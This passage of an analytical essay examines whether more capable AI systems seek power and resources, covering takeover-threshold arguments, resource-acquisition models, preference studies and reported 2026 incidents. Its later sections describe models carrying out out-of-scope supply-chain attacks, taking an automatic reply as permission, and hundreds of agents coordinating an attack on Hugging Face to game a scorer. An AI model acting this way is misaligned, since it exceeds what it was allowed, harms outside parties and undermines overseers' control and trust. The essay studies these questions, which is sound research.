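The agent that is easy to please takes the first position because it mainly wants to avoid the one bad port, while the agent that is hard to please takes the second because it mainly wants to reach the one good port. Which position most agents choose therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney's assumptions allow either, so an observer would need to know more about the agents' goals to predict their choice.

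The difficulty largely disappears when an agent can choose absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can pick its favourite outcome, so no agent that maximises expected utility would prefer another position. Absolute power is unlikely in practice, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He concludes that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining such power, unless they can expect a very good outcome anyway or would have to give up a great deal to gain it.

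Convergence predicts much less in a world of many rivals, where even the strongest agent can't hope for near-absolute power. Seeking power there is usually risky and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life. Rivals also affect how likely success must be for an attempt to take control to be worthwhile. Suppose full control is worth 1, and four equally strong AIs could take it together and share it equally, for 0.25 each. If cooperating with people is worth 0.2 to each AI and failing is worth 0, they need at least a 0.8 chance of success. A single AI that could take everything for itself would need only a 0.2 chance. Joining forces may raise the chance of success, but each AI has less to gain.

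Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion about the standard arguments for AI takeover. If an AI can take over the world very easily and in many different ways, it hardly needs to worry about failure and can probably find a way that avoids anything it dislikes doing, so even a slight preference for having taken over would be enough to motivate it. Without this advantage, its choice also depends on what it would lose and what else it could do. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would have this advantage if progress were extremely fast, but he thinks people may be able to prevent that, partly by using somewhat weaker AIs to improve security and oversight.

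An agent can gain power, as Tarsney defines it, without anyone else losing any. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion. Each has absolute power over the toppings, and nobody loses anything. An agent has to take power from others only if they want something different and won't give way. Tarsney doesn't calculate how likely random agents are to seek power when their chance of success is limited and failure would be very bad for them, though he thinks this would be the most interesting thing to calculate. The calculation would need realistic assumptions about goals, because agents with different goals have different thresholds for seeking power.

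### When taking resources pays

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources more directly. It divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and the resources it assigns there determine which actions are available. Actions can use up resources, produce them, or both. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and follows the strategy with the highest total.

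Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in one region but can gain resources there and eventually recover any it uses to do so, as solar panels eventually generate as much energy as was used to make them. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it possibly could without them, every optimal strategy includes taking some. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove this and also show that an agent that cares somewhat about the region still takes resources from it if its gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose in the region.

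One example of the model uses regions made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or spent. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and leaves the bit spent for good. It can also use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent starts with no energy and wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which starts as 000. It doesn't care about another region of three bits, where people live. If it can't touch the people's region, its best option is to burn one of its own bits and use the energy to turn another into a 1. If it can enter freely, it burns all three of the people's bits and turns its own region into 111.

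We can extend their example to see how ability changes the best plan. Suppose the agent must spend some energy to enter the people's region, and can get that energy only by first burning its own bits.

| Energy needed to enter | Number of 1s if it enters | Number of 1s if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

Entering is better only if it takes less than two units of energy. Suppose the people offer the agent one unit if it stays out for an agreed time, which would let it finish with two 1s without entering. It would accept if entering took two units or more, be indifferent if entering took one, and refuse if entering took none. An agent that is more capable, in that it can enter with less energy, therefore has less reason to trade.

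Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point against writers who expect intelligent machines to behave ethically because cooperation is so useful. They think this expectation is reasonable only while the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They also reject the suggestion that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because space contains far more energy. They argue that it could use both, and that each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day. To defend the suggestion, someone would have to show that the machine would lose more than it gained by taking Earth's resources.

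That argument is strong for a machine that nobody could resist but weaker for one that might fail, because the model contains no chance events and the agent knows what every action will lead to, so it never has to risk what it already has. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model isn't suited to working out when an agent with limited reasoning would start to behave this way. They expect a sufficiently powerful system to take the resources only if it can work out how.

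### When a more capable agent needs less

Capability can also reduce the need for resources. A chemist who finds a way to make a drug from seawater no longer needs the rare plant that used to supply it. In the model of regions, extra resources are useful only if they improve on the best result the agent could get without them. If the agent's own region is already 111, or the agent has enough energy to set it to 111, it has no use for the people's bits.

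Becoming more efficient can lead an agent to take fewer resources or more, depending on how much there is for it to do. Suppose one unit of energy could turn a whole region into 1s. The agent with three 0s would need only one of the people's bits instead of three. But if it also cared about a thousand other regions full of 0s, each bit would do three times as much good by its standards, so it would have more reason to take them all. Similarly, an AI that wants as much steel as possible can always use more ore, however little it needs per tonne.

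An agent with a limited goal can still have some use for more resources, as the agent with 32 paperclips did. Bostrom also imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use material from other star systems to build defences, or computers to calculate how to manage the planet better. It might never stop gathering material, because getting more would take less and less effort.

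A deadline can keep an agent from seeking more resources. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task, which might not have time to hack into more computers even if they would help. A more capable agent could break in faster, but it could also finish the task faster. If it can write the code in one minute, it gains nothing from spending two minutes on a break-in.

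Capability also affects what an agent can achieve by cooperating. Suppose one AI wants to cure a particular disease and another wants as much steel as possible. For each, a successful bid for power is worth 1 and a failed one 0, so the threshold probability of success, above which a bid is better than cooperating, equals the value of cooperating.

| Capability | Chance that a bid succeeds | Value of cooperating for the disease AI | Value of cooperating for the steel AI |
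|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

At low capability, both AIs cooperate because a bid for control would almost certainly fail. At medium capability, the steel AI makes a bid, because people want only so much steel, so cooperating will never get it most of what it wants. The disease AI cooperates at every level. As it becomes more capable, it gets better at finding a cure with the laboratories and funding that people willingly provide, so it has less to gain from taking control.

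With these values, a bid makes sense when its chance of failure is smaller than the share of the goal that cooperation would leave unachieved. For the disease AI at high capability, the chance of failure is 0.05 and that share is 0.01, so a bid does not make sense. If further progress cut the chance of failure to 0.001 while cooperation was still worth 0.99, the disease AI would have reason to make a bid too. The reduced need for power therefore outweighs the increased ability to get it when an agent's goal is limited, people are willing to help with it, and a bid still carries a real risk. The increased ability matters more when the goal is open-ended or conflicts with what people want, or when the risk of failure has almost vanished and the agent has no objection to taking control.

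## Whether more capable AI models pursue convergent sub-goals more often

In the steelworks example, the AI tried to take control once an upgrade raised its chance of success above its threshold, while the AI that wanted to cure a disease kept cooperating. Growing capability should therefore make some agents seek power and resources more often without changing how others behave. Researchers have begun to look for such changes in real models, with mixed results.

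### What would count as evidence

A clean test would put two models of different capability in the same situation with the same final goal. This is hard to arrange with language models because developers who train a more capable model usually also change how they train its values.

The test would also count attempts separately from successes, since the convergence thesis is about what agents pursue. If two burglars each try the same ten houses, and one gets into eight while the other gets into one, the police will record eight burglaries by the first and one by the second, even though both made ten attempts.

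If a more capable model really does attempt a sub-goal more often, the difference could have two causes. The model might recognize that the sub-goal would work, as Bostrom predicts, or it might be less inclined to avoid the harm involved. Researchers could separate these causes by making the sub-goal easier to achieve without changing the models. If the weaker model then tried as often as the stronger one, it had probably tried less often before because its chances of success were low.

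The studies so far each meet only some of these conditions.

### Whether larger models value things as means

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the stated preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had each model choose between pairs of them. They used these choices to estimate how much utility the model assigned to each outcome. More capable models, as measured by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

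Mazeika and colleagues designed 20 small scenarios to test whether models value some things as means to an end. Each scenario has two starting states and two final states, and each starting state leads to each final state with some probability. Suppose studying gives a student a 70% chance of passing an exam and not studying gives a 20% chance. If passing is worth 1 and failing 0, someone who values studying only as a means should value the two starting states at 0.7 and 0.2. They measured how far each model's utilities were from the closest values that fit this pattern, and called the gap "instrumentality loss".

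The loss was much smaller for more capable models. It stayed high when unrealistic probabilities replaced the original ones, which suggests that the models were rating each starting state by where it would really lead. This is some evidence that more capable models are better at recognising what would help, which the convergence argument requires. But the scenarios were about means in general, and the argument also requires models to value things like power.

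In the same study, the researchers separately scored each outcome by how much personal power it would give an AI, and checked whether models preferred higher-scoring outcomes. To test whether models would accept having their values changed, they described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and checked whether models disliked these futures more when the original preference was stronger.

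| What Mazeika and colleagues measured | Change as models become more capable |
|---|---|
| Valuing states as means to other states | Increases |
| Preference for power that doesn't involve coercion | No clear change |
| Preference for coercive power | Decreases |
| Acceptance of changes to the model's own values | Decreases |

The first and last rows fit Bostrom's thesis, since he expects capable agents to protect their final goals. The rows about power don't fit a simple prediction that preference for power increases with capability. All the models moderately preferred non-coercive power, and most of the larger ones were strongly averse to coercive power, though a few capable models were not.

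It is unclear why the models had these preferences. A model might dislike coercive power because its developers trained it to reject violence. It might dislike a future in which it preferred a parrot to a cure for cancer because that seems wrong to it, without having worked out that the change would make the cure less likely. Bostrom's argument concerns only cases where a model prefers an outcome because it would help achieve the model's goals.

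Stated preferences also don't fully predict behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, even the largest models named the option with the highest utility only a little over 60% of the time. The researchers say their results don't show that current models actively resist having their values changed.

They also found that more capable models had more similar utilities, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same text. Bostrom's thesis is about agents with different final goals, so if capable models already share many of their values, finding that they also share sub-goals is weaker evidence for it.

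### The hot mess hypothesis

Some researchers expect smarter systems to be worse at pursuing any single goal. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed this in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023). He argued that people who fear an AI will take over the world assume it will pursue one goal very consistently. He pointed out that humans are the most intelligent animals, yet they often change their aims and undermine their own plans.

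He tested the idea by surveying 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them together listed 60 AI models, living things, well-known people and organisations. A group of five then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and a separate group of six ranked them by coherence, which he described partly as how well an entity's behaviour fits the pursuit of one fixed set of goals. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

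Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment, and it measures opinions rather than behaviour. The six people who judged coherence often disagreed. He suggested that people may judge intelligent entities incoherent because they can't follow what those entities are doing. A crow might pursue its goals as consistently as a sea anemone does, but in ways that are harder for people to understand.

An agent can also achieve more while becoming less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein treats an agent's effectiveness as roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An agent that applies 60% of 10 units of ability puts 6 units towards its goal, while one that applies only 30% of 100 units puts in 30. A commenter on a later critique similarly says that Google is probably less well coordinated than when it had fewer than ten employees, but can do far more.

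*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* doubts that most researchers in the field assume a smart AI won't be a hot mess. The convergence thesis doesn't require an agent to be perfectly consistent. A man who changes careers every five years might still want savings throughout, because money would help with each new plan.

### Errors from bias and errors from variance

Sohl-Dickstein later worked on a more objective test. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and split their errors into two parts:

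error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers vary. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an average squared error of 4, all from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, all from variance. A third model, which alternates between 11 and 13, has an average squared error of 5, with 4 from bias and 1 from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model, 1 for the second and 0.2 for the third. They used related formulas for multiple-choice questions and software tasks.

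The split matters for sub-goals because a bid for power usually takes many steps in the same direction. If the steelworks AI made a mistake every week that diverted a little more ore to a furnace only it controls, the mistakes would add up to a bid for power, while unrelated mistakes such as losing an invoice one week and ordering too much coal the next would not.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more incoherent.

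The results for model size were less clear. On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance, as if they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

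Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for systems trained on a badly chosen objective, which could become very consistent at pursuing it because training would reward them for doing so.

### Replies to the incoherence results

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that error-incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that comes from variance, regardless of the error's size. Suppose training reduces a model's squared bias from 6 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 2. Its total error falls from 10 to 3 and its answers vary less, but its error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent because its answers have no variance.

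RobertM also thinks that, on balance, the results on model size count against the headline claim. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on four of five groups of general-knowledge questions and slightly more incoherent on the hardest group. He thinks the imitation experiment has little bearing on misalignment, because the smaller models failed from lack of skill rather than from pursuing a different goal.

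Sohl-Dickstein replied that the blog post about the paper had been hasty, and he revised it. He defended the paper itself, arguing that two of its three main comparisons, the 2023 survey and the imitation experiment, show a robust link between intelligence and incoherence. But the third, which uses real language models, had mixed results. His more modest claim, that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make the remaining errors more coherent, has better support. He also points out that AI companies work to reduce total error and do little to influence how it divides between bias and variance.

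*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about reasoning length. A long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the possible answers than a short one can, so longer attempts might vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that "incoherence" covers at least three problems with different causes and remedies.

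The paper measures only errors in a task's outcome, which is its biggest limitation as evidence about convergent sub-goals. An agent that fixes a bug by giving itself access to a server it shouldn't touch has made no error by this measure, because the code passes its tests. So the paper offers some reason to doubt that models will fail in a consistent direction, but little evidence about the steps they take when they succeed.

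### The UK comparison of OpenAI models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded models' actions rather than their answers in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026). A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. AISI gave OpenAI models a security test in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked simulated targets outside the test's scope. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off.

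According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

These figures seem to fit the convergence thesis, since gaining access to more systems is a way of acquiring resources, but they count only completed attacks. The table shows two invented explanations for the gap between Astra and Sol.

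| Model | Runs with an attempt | Attempts that succeed | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 40% | 73% | 29.2% |
| Sol, if it is just as willing but less skilled | 40% | 15.8% | 6.3% |
| Sol, if it is just as skilled but less willing | 8.6% | 73% | 6.3% |

The gap in skill between the two models may well be large. In a later AISI test on a well-defended simulated network, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This gives only a rough idea of the gap, because the task was different and the models were supposed to attack the network. AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity more often overall than the older models, which suggests that the models were not equally willing to do so. However, a weaker model might be just as willing but give up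 before doing anything that AISI would count as an attack.

A more capable model may also try more often because it expects to succeed. This would be a real change in which sub-goals it pursues, as the success threshold predicts. To show that this had happened, researchers would need the models' own estimates of their chances, or a version of the test in which the attack was equally easy for both models.

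### Prompts, awareness and training

The instructions may have encouraged the attacks. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra proposed an out-of-scope attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts. A model that learns that the permitted routes have failed has less to lose by trying one that isn't permitted.

Astra also often asked for permission before attacking. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so they never received this extra prompt. Asking first suggests that Astra had some concern for the rules, though an automatic reply was sometimes enough to satisfy it.

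AISI says the main limitation of its results is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation. A model that noticed this might attack more freely because no real person would be harmed, or behave better because it suspected someone was watching. More capable models are probably better at noticing signs of a test, so a difference between models could come from how often they notice a test rather than from how they would behave outside one.

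In an earlier incident at AISI, some AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had run seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs, and had deliberately given them internet access. OpenAI says that 2 of the 19 events involved Sol and the rest involved another company's models. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, attributes most of the incidents to Claude Mythos 5. He found it unsurprising that agents with internet access and no cyber-classifiers attacked real targets. The incident shows that such behaviour isn't confined to simulations, but we can't tell which model was most likely to do it without knowing how many runs each model had.

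Differences in training are harder to rule out. OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra describes changes to its alignment training, including the mix of early training data and how OpenAI later graded its behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take more access than it needed or get around controls in browsing and office work.

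OpenAI produced these findings about its own product, and it acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested limits what they show. They are compatible with AISI's results, because Astra could behave better than Sol in ordinary work and also be more likely to complete an attack in a security test whose permitted routes had failed. If both sets of results are right, knowing which of the two models is more capable isn't enough to predict which will overstep more often.

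### What the Hugging Face agents were trying to do

These comparisons give little evidence about why a model acts as it does, but an incident in July 2026 gives more. OpenAI was testing whether tens of thousands of agents, including copies of Sol and of an unreleased model, could break into software through a specified weakness. Some of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

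Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those had joined an attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and had started looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

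If that is right, the agents sought information and access as means to a passing score, much as one would expect from Bostrom's argument. They don't seem to have sought power for its own sake. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway. Agents with impossible tasks also had little to lose by cheating.

But the sub-goal rested on a mistake. The agents could already produce the answers that the scorer required, but they believed it would also check how they had got them. METR's understanding is that OpenAI hadn't implemented this check. Hundreds of agents therefore worked together to overcome an obstacle that didn't exist. The neighbour who drove to the empty supermarket also reasoned from a false belief, but the agents were capable enough to do far more because of theirs.

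The agents' cooperation also makes their behavior harder to interpret. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to produce information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this, unless it expected the others' discoveries to help it in return. Because the agents influenced one another, their 700 decisions to join the attack are much weaker evidence about what models tend to do than 700 independent decisions would be.

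METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so they had to rely heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They based their conclusion about motives partly on the written reasoning of the agents they were studying, which may not reflect everything that influenced those agents. The investigation also wasn't designed to compare a more capable model with a less capable one.

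It is also unclear where the behaviour came from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called on investigators to find out whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced it. Agents rewarded in training for tricking a scorer might look for the scorer's weaknesses out of habit. Without that history, agents would have had to work out for themselves that understanding the scorer would help, as Bostrom assumes in his argument.
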